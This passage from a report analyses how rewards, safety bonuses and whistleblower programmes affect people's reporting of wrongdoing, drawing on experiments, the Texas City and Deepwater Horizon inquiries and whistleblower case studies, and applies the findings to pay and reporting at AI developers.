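Schmolke and Utikal found no such backfire in a laboratory game with 505 participants in Germany. They put people in groups of five and gave everyone 100 points, each worth 5 cents. One player could switch to a less equal division that gave her and a second player 120 points each, left a third with 60, and didn't affect the other two. One of the unaffected players learned about the switch only if somebody paid 6 points to tell her. She could then take points away from the player who made it.

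The table shows the percentage of players who chose to report, depending on how the switch affected them.

| Incentive to report | Players who gained | Unaffected players | Players who lost | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 18 | 71 | 33 |
| Instruction to report | 47 | 41 | 76 | 55 |
| Reward of €0.50 | 44 | 88 | 100 | 77 |
| Reward of €2.50 | 78 | 94 | 94 | 89 |
| Fine of €0.50 for silence | 87 | 93 | 93 | 91 |
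| Fine of €2.50 for silence | 94 | 89 | 100 | 94 |

Staff who own shares in an AI developer are most like the players who gained from the wrongdoing. Hardly any of those players reported it without an incentive, and fewer than half did so for the smaller reward. Their reluctance reflects a conflict of interest rather than crowding out, and in this game a larger reward was needed to overcome it.

Reporting rose from 33 to 55 per cent, even though the instruction was a single sentence in the rules with no penalty attached. Fines worked slightly better than rewards. But an authority can fine people for silence only if it finds out what they knew, which is rarely possible when it depends on them for the information.

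Even the smaller reward was larger than the cost of reporting, so it could have hidden some crowding out. Schmolke and Utikal acknowledge that an even smaller reward might have reduced reporting. Each figure for a type of player comes from only 15 to 18 people.

Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, designed a game to test whether a reward reduces the credit people get for reporting. They assigned 471 students in California to be members of small firms or of the public. A firm's manager could "break the law", which made money for everyone in the firm at the public's expense. An employee could report this at a cost of $2.50, and in some sessions received a $5 reward for doing so. In some sessions members of the public knew that the manager's act cost them money, and in some they could send the employee a smiling or frowning face.

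| What the public knew and could do | Reported without reward (%) | Reported with reward (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the harm, could not respond | 19 | 59 |
| Unaware of the harm, could respond | 9 | 40 |
| Aware of the harm, could not respond | 23 | 21 |
| Aware of the harm, could respond | 18 | 57 |

When the public knew about the harm, letting them respond to whistleblowers raised reporting from 21 to 57 per cent among employees rewarded for reporting, but made little difference among those who weren't. In an earlier version with fewer participants, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2017) found that the public was more likely to approve of whistleblowers who received a reward. They suggest that people may have taken the reward as a sign that reporting was the right thing to do. At least among strangers, these findings count against the prediction from Bénabou and Tirole's 2006 model that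 rewards would make people more likely to suspect whistleblowers of greed.

The reward had no effect when the public knew about the harm but couldn't respond. Butler and his co-authors speculate that knowing this gave employees a stronger moral reason to report, which the money then displaced. But unpaid employees reported only slightly more often in this case than when the public was unaware (23 against 19 per cent), which is little evidence of a stronger motive. The groups were also small, with five of 22 employees reporting without a reward and five of 24 with one. The researchers hadn't designed the game to look for this effect, and it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

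### Telling the company or telling the government

A government reward can also discourage people from reporting internally. If a company fixes a problem after an employee reports it to her manager, there may be no penalty from which to pay her a reward. Iwasaki (2025), in *Environmental Governance and Whistleblower Rewards*, calls this a discouragement effect. The effect is a price effect rather than crowding out, since the employee may care as much as before.

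Iwasaki asked 315 American adults to imagine working at a carmaker that was illegally leaving an emissions device off its new cars. They could tell the company's compliance department at once, or spend about four weeks gathering evidence for the regulator while the pollution continued. When no reward was offered, 83 per cent said they would probably report internally and 75 per cent said they would probably go to the regulator.

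Of the 78 people who were not inclined to go to the regulator, 73 per cent said they would do so for $200,000, about three times the median annual household income. But for the same sum, 29 per cent of those who had intended to report internally would no longer do so first. More than half of this group said less than $50,000 would be enough. Much of the decline in internal reporting may therefore occur even with small rewards, so cutting the size of a reward might not prevent it.

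Iwasaki measured how much participants cared about others by having them divide money between themselves and another person. Sixty-one per cent of the more generous participants said they would always report internally first, even if it cost them the reward, compared with 45 per cent of the more selfish ones. If safety staff are unusually concerned about others, a government reward should draw fewer of them away from internal channels. People on lower incomes were also easier to discourage from reporting internally. This suggests that well-paid staff would be less tempted by a reward, but only nine participants had a household income of $150,000 or more.

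Iwasaki concludes that the discouragement effect is too small to be a reason against rewards. That seems to understate the problem in an industry where a company may need to stop a release within days, since losing almost three in ten early warnings could be harmful. However, the figure may be too high, because Iwasaki asked people what sum would put them off, which invites them to name one, and told them they would lose the reward if the company solved the problem. He also expects companies to take internal reports more seriously when staff have a reason to go to the government, an effect that a survey about an imaginary company can't measure.

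People's willingness to report internally also depends on who receives the report. In a second game, Schmolke and Utikal varied whether the person with the power to punish had gained or lost from the misconduct. Among players who had lost from it, 76 per cent reported when that person had also lost, but only 41 per cent did when that person had gained. They expected someone who had gained to punish more lightly, and they were right. In an experiment in *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023), people likewise used internal channels when punishment was severe and certain. An evaluator who wants an AI developer to delay a launch has the same reason to doubt a manager whose bonus depends on that launch.

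### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure reporting. *Whistleblowing Paradigms* (Fischer and Gollwitzer, 2023) divides the methods into imaginary scenarios, memories of real events, staged situations and economic games. In a scenario, people lose nothing by saying they would report. About four in five of Iwasaki's participants said they would report without a reward, but only a third of Schmolke and Utikal's players did, although reporting cost them just 30 cents. Schmolke and Utikal also cite a meta-analysis that found only a weak link between intending to report and actually reporting.

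Games have the opposite weakness, because the stakes are real but tiny and the players are strangers who will never work together again. In both games, players committed to a decision about reporting before they knew whether anyone had cheated. Only about 8 per cent of the managers in California broke the law, so very few employees had to watch their report take effect.

Rewards can fail when people make real decisions and appear to work in surveys. The reward in Afghanistan reduced actual reports about colleagues, while most of Iwasaki's reluctant participants said that money would persuade them.

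The size of the reward explains more. In both games it exceeded the cost of reporting, while the students in the accounting study considered a fraud that would earn them nothing to report. A reward is most likely to fail when it makes people think about money but doesn't cover what they stand to lose. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the same $1.30 had opposite effects on the Afghan employees depending on whether their colleagues might be punished, even though they saw reporting as equally risky in both cases.

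*For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes an argument by Ronghuo Zheng and Lin Nan that very large rewards can also reduce whistleblowing. None of the experiments described here can test this, because their real payments never exceeded a few dollars per report.

Whether people think reporting is right seems to matter at least as much as the size of the reward. In Feldman and Lobel's survey, people were more willing to report misconduct they considered severe. The manager in the California game was plainly breaking the law, and participants had no loyalty to her beyond what a few team exercises had created. In the Afghan schools, 42 per cent of employees thought that reporting an absent colleague was wrong even without payment. A reward can look like compensation for the trouble when people agree that an act deserves to be reported, and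 like payment for betrayal when they disagree. To test this properly, researchers would have to offer the same reward for reporting acts that people condemn to different degrees.

### Concerns that involve no broken law

A safety researcher may believe that her company's tests are too weak to support a release, although no law requires better ones. Without a violation there is no penalty, so she can expect no government reward. She is in much the same position as the accountant who finds a fraud too small to earn a reward. If a well-known reward programme has led her to think of reporting in financial terms, she may be less likely to raise a lawful but dangerous decision than if the programme didn't exist. She might also wait until the problem becomes a violation, by which time the model may already be in use.

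This risk is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. It consists mainly of accounting students' predictions about an imagined employee, and a researcher who has spent years on AI safety probably has firmer motives than that employee. None of these experiments asked people to report a decision that was lawful but possibly dangerous.

An internal reward could cover such concerns, but colleagues are more likely to disagree about whether the report was a responsible warning or an exaggeration. A bonus for the person who stopped a launch could look like a payment for hurting the team that built the product. The Afghan results suggest that a reward would do the most harm where staff already object to paying for reports, so a developer should find out whether its staff object before offering one.

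The same results suggest that protecting colleagues from punishment could reduce the harm, since the reward increased reporting when they were safe. This fits Reason's advice to separate the people who collect reports from those who discipline staff. Yet without a reward, employees reported less than half as often when they knew the ministry would not see the names. A developer could try to address both concerns by promising to fix the problem without punishing the people who caused it. Fiorin didn't test that combination, because the guarantee that protected colleagues also meant the ministry would not act on the reports.

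A clear duty to report may be a cheaper place to start than paying for reports. The instruction to report in Schmolke and Utikal's game worked even though the players had broken no law and faced no penalty for silence. A developer could likewise require evaluators to record any serious doubt about a test, whether or not it involves a violation. However, an evaluator who expects retaliation has much more to lose by complying than the strangers in the experiment did.

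Money may also fail to address the main reasons people don't report wrongdoing. Iwasaki cites a survey of American employees in which 59 per cent of those who had not reported misconduct internally said one reason was that they expected no corrective action, 46 per cent feared retaliation, and 39 per cent doubted that they would remain anonymous. Schmolke and Utikal describe a laboratory experiment by Stikeleather in which people on higher wages, and those who felt morally obliged to report, reported more often, which left less room for a reward to increase reporting. Safety staff are well paid and many presumably feel such an obligation, so a reward is likely to influence them less than evidence that the company has acted on earlier reports and protected the people who made them.

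## Safety bonuses: accident inquiries and company records

In the experiments on reporting, participants earned money for revealing a problem. Companies in heavy industry more often reward a record of few problems, through annual bonuses that depend partly on safety figures. Investigators have examined some of these bonuses after major accidents. Their findings involve real jobs and large sums, but they come only from companies that had already had a major accident.

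### BP's Texas City refinery

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board investigated the explosion and published its findings in *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). A separate panel, chaired by former Secretary of State James Baker and usually called the Baker panel, reviewed safety culture at all five of BP's US refineries (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007). It did not investigate the cause of the explosion.

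Both inquiries distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety means preventing slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one person at a time. Process safety means preventing the leaks, fires and explosions that can kill many. BP managers' bonuses depended largely on their annual performance contracts. According to the Baker panel, neither these contracts nor the refineries' bonus schemes had included process safety targets, and until 2005 the only safety indicators in the refineries' business plans were two injury rates.

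Injury rates at BP's Texas City refinery improved while the plant deteriorated. In July 2004, its managers reported their "best ever" injury rate to the head of BP's refining business. Accidents killed three workers at the site that year, but the standard US injury rate doesn't include deaths. Leaks and similar releases rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004.

On 15 March 2005, eight days before the explosion, the site's safety plan listed as a key risk that someone would probably be killed at the refinery in the next 12 to 18 months. It also listed the risk that staff were not reporting all incidents for fear of the consequences. Two days later, the refinery's top manager told supervisors that the year's safety performance "may be the best ever". He praised them for efforts that had led a senior executive to raise the site's bonus scores.

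The U.S. Chemical Safety Board also found that BP's refining executives had considered stepping in at Texas City but decided against it because injury rates had improved. This is unusually direct evidence that a safety metric kept people who could have acted on a danger from seeing it. But the executives might have trusted the same figure even if no bonus had depended on it, so it's hard to tell how much of the harm came from the bonuses rather than the metric itself.

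The evidence suggests that the bonuses had not crowded out people's concern for safety. A few months before the explosion, consultants surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112. The consultants said they had never seen such "intensity of worry" about a catastrophe among the people working closest to the equipment. They thought managers watched personal safety more closely because it "counted" for or against them while they were in the job, whereas the results of neglecting equipment might not appear until someone else had the job. This is the multitask problem, made worse by the delay before neglect does visible damage.

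Differences between BP's refineries are another reason not to blame bonuses for everything. In the Baker panel's survey, 95 per cent of employees in relevant jobs at the Cherry Point refinery in Washington state believed the culture there encouraged people to raise process safety concerns, compared with 72 per cent at Texas City and 67 per cent at Toledo. BP had not set process safety targets at any of the three, so a lack of targets can't explain the gap. The panel attributed Cherry Point's strength to trust between managers and staff, a stable workforce and the refinery's small size. However, it carried out the survey in 2006, after the explosion had changed attitudes at Texas City.

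After the explosion, BP dismissed three hourly workers and three low-level supervisors. Its chief executive's bonus for 2005 was 40 per cent lower than for 2004, despite record financial results. The panel took the reduction to be at least partly a penalty for the accident, but had too little information to conclude that BP had held accountable the executives ranked between the supervisors and the chief executive. Dismissing only junior staff is unlikely to build the trust that Reason's just culture requires.

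### Transocean's safety bonus for 2010

On 20 April 2010, an explosion killed 11 people, nine of them Transocean employees, on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig Transocean was operating for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. The following year, Transocean told its shareholders that 2010 had been its best year for safety by two statistical measures. When the US Securities and Exchange Commission asked for more detail, Transocean (2011) explained how it had calculated its executives' bonuses.

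Safety determined a quarter of the annual cash bonus, split equally between the two statistics. One was the number of recordable injuries and illnesses per 200,000 hours worked. A death counted the same as an injury that needed slightly more than first aid. The rate was 0.74 against a target of 0.73. Under the formula, this earned 95 per cent of the target payment.

Deaths have little effect on such a rate. If a company's employees work 40 million hours a year, a rate of 0.74 means 148 cases, and nine deaths add only 0.045 to the rate. The company could offset all nine in the rate by preventing nine minor injuries elsewhere.

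The other statistic scored each incident by how serious it could have been, from 1 for minor first aid to 30 for a death. This was better because it counted near-misses, but an incident that could have killed many people scored no higher than one that could have killed one person. The manager responsible for the rig assigned the score, though the company reviewed it. Transocean beat its target on this measure, which earned 135 per cent of the target payment and brought the formula's overall safety result to 115 per cent.

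The board's compensation committee then cut the injury-rate part to zero because of the deaths, which left a safety payment of 67.4 per cent of target. Claims Journal's *Transocean Executives Get Safety Bonuses Despite Gulf Oil Spill Deaths* (2011) puts the chief executive's total bonus at $374,062, part of a package the Associated Press valued at $5.8 million. Transocean's percentages imply that about $140,000 of that bonus was for safety and that the committee's cut cost him about $100,000, less than 2 per cent of the package. Dittrick's *Transocean executives to donate safety bonuses* reports that, after widespread press coverage, the senior executives said they would give their safety bonuses to a fund for the victims' families.

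The committee had penalised executives for deaths before. It withheld the safety payment for 2008 and, after deaths in four regions, the whole executive bonus for 2009. Transocean's leaders therefore had good reason to expect that a fatal accident would cost them money, but this didn't prevent the disaster. Such penalties may still prevent some accidents, since nobody knows how many there would have been without them. But Transocean's penalties were small compared with its executives' other incentives. In 2010, the safety part of the chief executive's target bonus was worth $225,000, while his target award of shares and options was worth $5.4 million, 24 times as much.

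Hopkins and Maslen studied bonuses at eleven companies in hazardous industries for their book *Risky Rewards*. They found that bonuses for financial performance generally outweigh those for safety, often overwhelmingly for top leaders.

### Why a clean record reveals so little

Disasters are so rare that a manager can usually earn a bonus for avoiding them whether or not she is careful. Suppose a plant has a 2 per cent chance of a disaster each year and its manager receives $100,000 for every year without one. Her expected bonus is $98,000. If she cuts maintenance and the risk doubles to 4 per cent, her expected bonus falls by $2,000, to $96,000. If the cut also earns her a $10,000 bonus for saving money, she comes out $8,000 ahead on average.

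Hopkins and Maslen examine one remedy, deferring the bonus for several years. Suppose the company holds back the $100,000 for ten years and pays it only if there has been no disaster. At an annual risk of 2 per cent, she has an 82 per cent chance of receiving it. At 4 per cent, the chance is 66 per cent, so doubling the risk for the whole period lowers her expected bonus by about $15,000, more than she gains from the saving. Deferral also creates less temptation to hide incidents than an injury count does, because an explosion is hard to hide.

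This would be harder to apply at an AI developer, because ten years is a very long time in the industry and it may be impossible to establish whether a particular model contributed to a later harm. Shares that vest over several years also defer pay, but they reward employees for the company's value rather than its safety.

Another remedy is to pay managers for how well they control the risk of a catastrophe instead of waiting to see whether one happens. Texas City provides a small test of this. The refinery tracked how many of the improvements required under its process safety programme it had completed on time. In 2002 the figure was 95 per cent. BP removed the measure from the bonus formula in 2003, and by 2004 the figure was 79 per cent, against a target of 90. The refinery's process safety manager linked the fall to the change in the formula. (The Baker panel wrote that BP's bonus schemes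 had historically contained no process safety targets, so the two inquiries don't fully agree about what the old formula covered.)

If the manager was right, the bonus had been getting repairs and checks done, and effort dropped once the payment stopped. The payment could have weakened people's own reasons for finishing this work, but managers could equally have turned to whatever still earned a bonus. The refinery was also short of money and changed its leaders often during these years, so the bonus may not have been the cause. Completing an item also doesn't mean that someone has fixed the problem, and the consultants described a high risk of a "check the box" mentality at the site.

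Maslen and Hopkins's article *Do incentives work?* draws on interviews, observation and documents from eleven companies in oil and gas, petrochemicals, pipelines and mining. They found discomfort with the idea that money might influence safety decisions, but they argue that bonuses did affect managers' priorities, partly because managers needed approval and recognition of their contribution. Managers took a bonus as a sign of what the company valued. They conclude that if companies continue to pay for business results, they should also pay for preventing major accidents.

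This conclusion applies to people who already have a financial reason to neglect safety. An executive at an AI developer who earns a bonus for launching products on time may need a safety bonus to offset it. The company could also reduce the launch bonus, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory would suggest. An evaluator with no launch bonus has nothing to offset, so this argument is not a reason to pay her for safety results.

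The choice of measure also matters. The number of harmful outputs that users report each quarter resembles an injury rate. Such reports are frequent and mostly minor, so a fall in their number is little evidence about whether a model could help someone build a weapon or evade the company's monitoring. A developer could track process safety more closely by measuring the share of serious findings it resolves before release and the share of releases that get the full testing time originally planned. Managers could still manipulate both measures by closing findings without solving them or by planning less testing from the start.

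### Do rewards for few injuries suppress reports?

An injury count can fall because fewer people get hurt or because fewer injured people report it. The most thorough official review of this problem is *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. It distinguishes schemes that reward low injury rates from those that reward behaviour such as pointing out hazards.

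GAO found 26 relevant studies of workplace safety. Six evaluated incentive schemes, but only two of those measured the effect on reporting, and neither found one. This is weak evidence that incentives don't suppress reporting, because both studies relied on what employees said about reporting, and only one, a survey of nurses in two states, concerned rewards for low injury rates.

Three other studies found fewer injuries where companies used incentive schemes, but the counts would also be lower if workers hid their injuries. To tell the difference, researchers would need a record of injuries that doesn't depend on workers reporting them to their employer, such as medical files. Some experts GAO interviewed said researchers can't access these files.

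Several experts and industry officials nevertheless believed that rewards for low injury rates discourage workers from reporting injuries. They thought the risk was high when injuries were minor or easy to hide and the reward was large, and higher still when one injury lost a whole team its reward, because colleagues would press the injured person not to report it. A study of a large retail chain offers some indirect support. It found evidence that drug testing after accidents discouraged workers from reporting minor injuries, which suggests that people hide injuries when reporting them could have bad consequences for them personally.

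Rewards for low injury rates were common. GAO estimated that 22 per cent of American manufacturers had them in 2010, including 45 per cent of those with at least 250 workers. Most of these companies never had a disaster like Texas City, so the inquiries can't show that such bonuses usually lead to one.

Customers may have encouraged the schemes. Among manufacturers that did contract work, 38 per cent of those asked for their injury rates by potential customers had such a scheme, compared with 13 per cent of the rest. The estimates are imprecise, and companies in dangerous trades may be more likely both to be asked and to offer rewards. But AI developers could face the same pressure if customers or regulators start to compare them by their number of reported incidents.

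Later evidence comes mostly from interviews. SHP (2022), a trade magazine article about a study of energy companies, reports that annual cash bonuses based on safety outcomes had limited influence on behaviour. They might appear to work only because they reduce reporting. Many interviewees still supported including safety in bonuses because it signalled that safety mattered as much as profit and production. Interviews can't show how many incidents staff hid, but they suggest that removing a safety bonus could signal that safety matters less, unless the company explains its decision.

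Bonuses are not the only reason workers leave incidents unreported. In the Baker panel's survey, 47 per cent of operators and 61 per cent of contractors at Texas City agreed that workers generally didn't bother to report minor process incidents. Only 29 per cent of operations managers agreed, so managers seem to have underestimated the problem. The safety figures in BP's bonus plans counted injuries, and most minor process incidents injure nobody, so reporting one would rarely have affected a bonus. Fear of blame, or doubt that anyone would act on a report, probably explains more of the underreporting.

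According to SHRM's *OSHA Targets Safety Incentive Programs*, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration warned in a March 2012 memo that linking managers' bonuses to lower reported injury rates could lead to unlawful discrimination against workers who report injuries. In 2018 the agency clarified that employers may reward low reported injury rates if they take adequate steps to ensure workers still feel free to report injuries.

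### The arithmetic of hiding an incident

Suppose an AI developer promises each of the 20 people on a team $10,000 if the team logs no safety incidents during the year. In November, one of them discovers that a model had internet access during a test that was meant to be offline. If she logs the incident, the team loses $200,000. If the team keeps quiet, there is a 30 per cent chance that someone else in the company will find out and the team will lose the money anyway. Reporting the incident therefore costs each person $10,000, while hiding it costs each person an expected $3,000.

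The table shows how different rules would change the choice.

| Rule | Cost to each person of reporting | Expected cost to each person of hiding | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus lost whenever an incident comes to light | $10,000 | $3,000 | Hide, by $7,000 |
| Same, but a hidden incident costs $20,000 if discovered | $10,000 | $6,000 | Hide, by $4,000 |
| Same as the first, plus $8,000 to everyone on the team for a report | $2,000 | $3,000 | Report, by $1,000 |
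| Bonus lost only for incidents the team hid | $0 | $3,000 | Report, by $3,000 |
| No bonus | $0 | $0 | No difference |

Better detection alone isn't enough, because even with a 90 per cent chance of discovery, hiding an incident would cost each person $9,000 on average, still less than reporting it. With a 30 per cent chance of discovery, reporting would become cheaper only if each person lost more than $33,000 when a hidden incident was discovered.

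Paying for reports can work, but it is clumsy, because the company takes $10,000 from each person and then gives back $8,000. Paying only the person who reports would be cheaper but probably worse. An $8,000 reward would leave her $1,000 better off than if she had kept quiet, but it would cost her 19 colleagues an expected $133,000 in total. In the Afghan schools, many employees objected to making money from a colleague's punishment, and here one person would gain while the rest of the team lost money.

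Removing the safety bonus leaves employees no financial reason to hide or report an incident, so the decision depends on their conscience, their fear of blame and how they expect the company to respond. Keeping the bonus for teams that report their own incidents gives them a small reason to be honest, but the company then pays them even in a year when a lot went wrong.

The evaluators in the example think only about money. Many real evaluators would log the incident anyway, and some would be horrified at the idea of hiding it. The $7,000 is better understood as an incentive to hide the incident, which each person's conscience has to overcome. If a company removes the bonus, it doesn't need to know how strong each person's conscience is.

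### Forgiving and rewarding reports

The NASA aviation scheme that Reason described usually spared pilots punishment for inadvertent violations they promptly reported, rather than paying them for reports. This is like the rule in the table under which a team loses money only for incidents it hides. The protection is worth most to the person who made the mistake, who probably also knows most about it. Nobody has to set a price for a report, and people have less reason to send in trivial reports than they would if they were paid, because a pilot with nothing to confess gains little from the protection.

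An AI developer could promise not to discipline an evaluator or lower her performance rating if she discloses an error in her own test within, say, ten days. The promise would do less for someone who reports a decision by her managers, because she has made no error to forgive and fears retaliation for the report itself.

GAO estimated that 14 per cent of American manufacturers rewarded workers for acts such as identifying hazards or suggesting improvements. The evidence on these schemes is thin but somewhat more encouraging than for rewards tied to injury rates. A 2002 study found lower injury rates where employers rewarded behaviour and no effect where they rewarded low injury rates. A 2007 study found that rewards for behaviour had no effect on the reporting of injuries and near-misses. GAO judged that none of the six studies it reviewed could support general conclusions.

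Workers may also want something other than money or prizes. Houette and colleagues did 41 interviews and observed work at eight sites in three countries. Managers and supervisors assumed that material awards were especially motivating, but many employees preferred symbolic recognition, training, professional development and investment in their wellbeing. Employees also tended to prefer group recognition to individual rewards. People may understate their interest in money when a researcher asks, but the preference for recognition is consistent with the results of the field experiments in Zambia and at Wikipedia.

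If a developer thanks a whole team for the quality of its incident reports, colleagues have a reason to encourage the person who speaks up, whereas a group bonus for a clean record gives them a reason to discourage her, because they lose money over an incident. GAO found that the general safety culture seemed to matter more than any single scheme. In three of the four studies that looked at this, people were more likely to report injuries or accidents where the culture was good.

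### What technology companies tie to executive pay

Microsoft is the clearest case of a large technology company paying its leaders for a kind of safety. In 2023, hackers linked to China broke into the email accounts of senior US officials through Microsoft's systems, and a federal review board later criticised the company's security culture. Microsoft announced in May 2024 that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress on security. Its president, Brad Smith, told a congressional committee the following month that cybersecurity would determine a third of the individual-performance part of each senior executive's bonus. The company also made security part of every employee's performance review.

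The compensation committee of Microsoft's board judges each executive's work on security, so the bonus isn't simply calculated from the number of breaches. That reduces the temptation to hide breaches, provided the committee understands security well enough not to rely on what executives tell it. As at Transocean, the sums are modest compared with share awards. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked for a smaller cash bonus for the 2024 financial year because of the security failures, and received $5.2 million instead of about $10.7 million. His total pay still rose by 63 per cent, to $79.1 million, mainly because of his shares. The policy covers the security of Microsoft's products and systems, which overlaps with AI safety but leaves out much of what safety staff do, such as testing whether a model deceives its users.

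Among listed companies generally, bonuses connected with AI mostly reward people for using more of it. Haggerty's *AI in Incentive Plans* describes a review by the pay consultancy Pearl Meyer of about 2,500 proxy statements filed in 2026, the documents in which US public companies tell shareholders how they pay executives. Only 58 companies, about 2 per cent, included AI in executive incentives. Of these, 12 per cent had a separate AI measure, 60 per cent included AI in wider goals such as modernising the business, and 28 per cent considered it when judging an executive's individual performance.

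Most of the 58 rewarded adoption, new capabilities or transformation of the business. A few included some form of oversight. One financial company's goals covered AI governance as well as adoption, and another company assessed an executive partly on setting guidelines for AI use and managing its risks. Haggerty warns that a measure based on deployment may reward executives for introducing tools that nobody really uses. He doesn't discuss the risk that executives will introduce tools before anyone has checked that they are safe.

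Batish and Gordon, in *AI as a Performance Metric*, give examples from 2025 of pay goals tied to AI, none of which concerned its safety. The chipmaker Qorvo based 20 per cent of a long-term award on exploring and deploying AI tools. Juniper Networks gave a 10 per cent weight to winning business from AI, and the drug developer Recursion gave about 17 per cent to leading the use of data and AI in its field. Ralph Lauren planned to replace measures of citizenship and sustainability with measures of how well its executives understood and used AI.

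These companies mainly use AI or sell to those who build it, so their bonuses are weak evidence of how the developers of the most capable models pay people. But they show what boards find easy to reward. A company can count the employees who use a new tool much more easily than it can measure the harm it avoided by delaying one, and a developer that wanted to reward caution would face the same difficulty.

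No AI developer appears to have disclosed a bonus for its safety staff that depends on a measure of safety. Such bonuses may exist undisclosed, because listed companies have to explain the pay of their top executives but not of ordinary evaluators, and privately held developers don't have to file proxy statements. An AI developer could easily clear this up by publishing whether any employee's bonus falls when someone logs an incident or delays a release.

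## Whistleblower rewards: case files, programme records and AI law

Whistleblower rewards come from the government, whereas safety bonuses come from the employer, who may prefer a clean record to an honest one. The employer usually loses money when an employee earns a whistleblower reward. The United States has paid these rewards for decades, so there are records of who reported and what happened to them. These cases involve far larger sums and risks than the experiments on reporting, but no government has assigned rewards at random, so it's harder to tell what effect the money had.

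### Thirty well-known cases

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers cases from 1978 to 2020, drawn at random from lists of notable whistleblowers on Wikipedia and at the Government Accountability Project, an American whistleblower support group. The researchers spent one and a half to three hours on most cases, comparing interviews with news reports and academic articles. They recorded a motive only where the evidence was reasonably clear, and could record several for one person.

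| Motive | Present | Absent | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | 26 | 0 | 4 |
| Grudge | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Financial | 8 | 22 | 0 |
| Protection or anonymity | 8 | 19 | 3 |
| Social status | 1 | 19 | 10 |

At least 87 per cent therefore had a moral motive, and 27 per cent had a financial one. Some of the financial motives had nothing to do with whistleblower rewards, because Beri and Baker also counted people, such as auditors, who could expect their own organisation to pay them for finding wrongdoing. Only five people hoped for money from outside their organisation. Money could have been the sole motive in just one case, that of Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud.

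Few of the 30 had much chance of a payment, and only four used a legal channel that could have paid them. Three sued under the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue companies for defrauding the US government and keep a share of the money recovered. Two of the three won. The fourth, John Barnett, filed a retaliation complaint, which can bring compensation but not a reward. So the 27 per cent figure doesn't measure how many people would respond to money if it were widely available.

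Employers or others retaliated against 57 to 67 per cent of the whistleblowers, a range that reflects cases where the facts are unknown. Between 20 and 30 per cent lost their jobs unjustly, and four people received death threats. Reporting harmed the careers of about half. The main obstacles they had to overcome were social pressure, fear of retaliation and doubt that anyone would act on the report, each present in at least 40 per cent of cases.

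The sample contains only people who reported successfully, so the percentages don't show whether a motive made people more likely to report. Suppose 1,000 employees discover wrongdoing and 870 of them think it is morally wrong. If 10 per cent of those 870 and 10 per cent of the other 130 report it, 87 of the 100 whistleblowers will have a moral motive, even though conscience made no difference to who reported. To learn how much conscience or money matters, researchers also need to know about the people who stayed silent. Beri and Baker looked for information on silent colleagues and used it in judging motives, but it was too patchy to publish.

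The sample is also skewed towards famous cases. Only four of the 30 whistleblowers sought anonymity, probably because a named person makes a better news story. A case may also become famous partly because the employer retaliated, so the retaliation rate in the sample could be higher than the rate for whistleblowers in general. Beri and Baker acknowledge most of these problems. They still conclude that the benefits of rewards outweigh the risk of crowding out, but they base this on other research and the record of existing programmes, because their own cases include too few people who could earn a reward.

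### People who could expect a reward

Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2010) interviewed 26 people who had brought cases against pharmaceutical companies under the False Claims Act. The act entitled them to 15 to 25 per cent of the money recovered, according to Beri and Baker, but the interviewees most often gave integrity, justice and altruism as their motives. Half reported stress-related health problems, such as panic attacks and insomnia.

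These interviews show that someone who receives a large reward can also have a moral motive. They are weaker evidence that the reward had no influence, because few people would tell an interviewer that they had exposed a dangerous practice for the money. They also can't rule out crowding out, because Kesselheim's team interviewed only people who had brought cases, which excludes anyone put off reporting by the prospect of payment.

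A comparison between industries comes closer to measuring the effect of rewards. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) examined who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care, where the government is a major customer and employees can often sue under the False Claims Act, compared with 14 per cent in other industries.

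Employees exposed a much larger share of frauds where rewards were available, which is the opposite of what we would expect if money mainly drove away conscientious people. But health care differs from other industries in more than its rewards. Its employees may, for example, feel a stronger duty to patients or find fraudulent bills easier to spot. The study also covers only frauds that somebody exposed, so it can't show what share of all fraud employees reported.

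### More reports or better ones

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has run its reward programme since 2011. It received about 3,000 tips in the 2012 financial year and, according to Beri and Baker, about 24,980 in 2024. In 2024, 47 people received an award, or roughly one for every 530 tips. Most tips clearly earn nothing, although this ratio isn't a true success rate because awards usually follow tips from earlier years.

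The growth in tips is a poor measure of how many people reported something useful. According to the SEC's annual report for 2024, two people submitted more than 14,000 of that year's tips, and everyone else submitted fewer than 11,000. Critics cited by Beri and Baker argue that the SEC has too few people to sort the tips. With 30 to 50 staff, each would have to handle 500 to 830 tips a year.

Lawsuits provide better evidence on quality. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) examined cases under the False Claims Act and found that stronger financial incentives led to more lawsuits and longer government investigations. The government also joined a larger share of the lawsuits, and a larger share settled.

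If the extra money had attracted mostly weak claims, these shares should have fallen. The result suggests that rewards brought in better reports as well as more of them. Companies sometimes settle weak cases to avoid the expense of a trial, so a settlement is an imperfect sign that the whistleblower was right. The government's decision to join a case is stronger evidence, because the government then has to commit its own lawyers.

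Bringing a lawsuit takes far more effort than sending the SEC a tip, and most people need a lawyer willing to take the case. These hurdles probably filter out many weak claims. An AI reward programme that accepted tips through an online form would lack that filter, so it might be more like the SEC's programme, which receives thousands of unhelpful tips.

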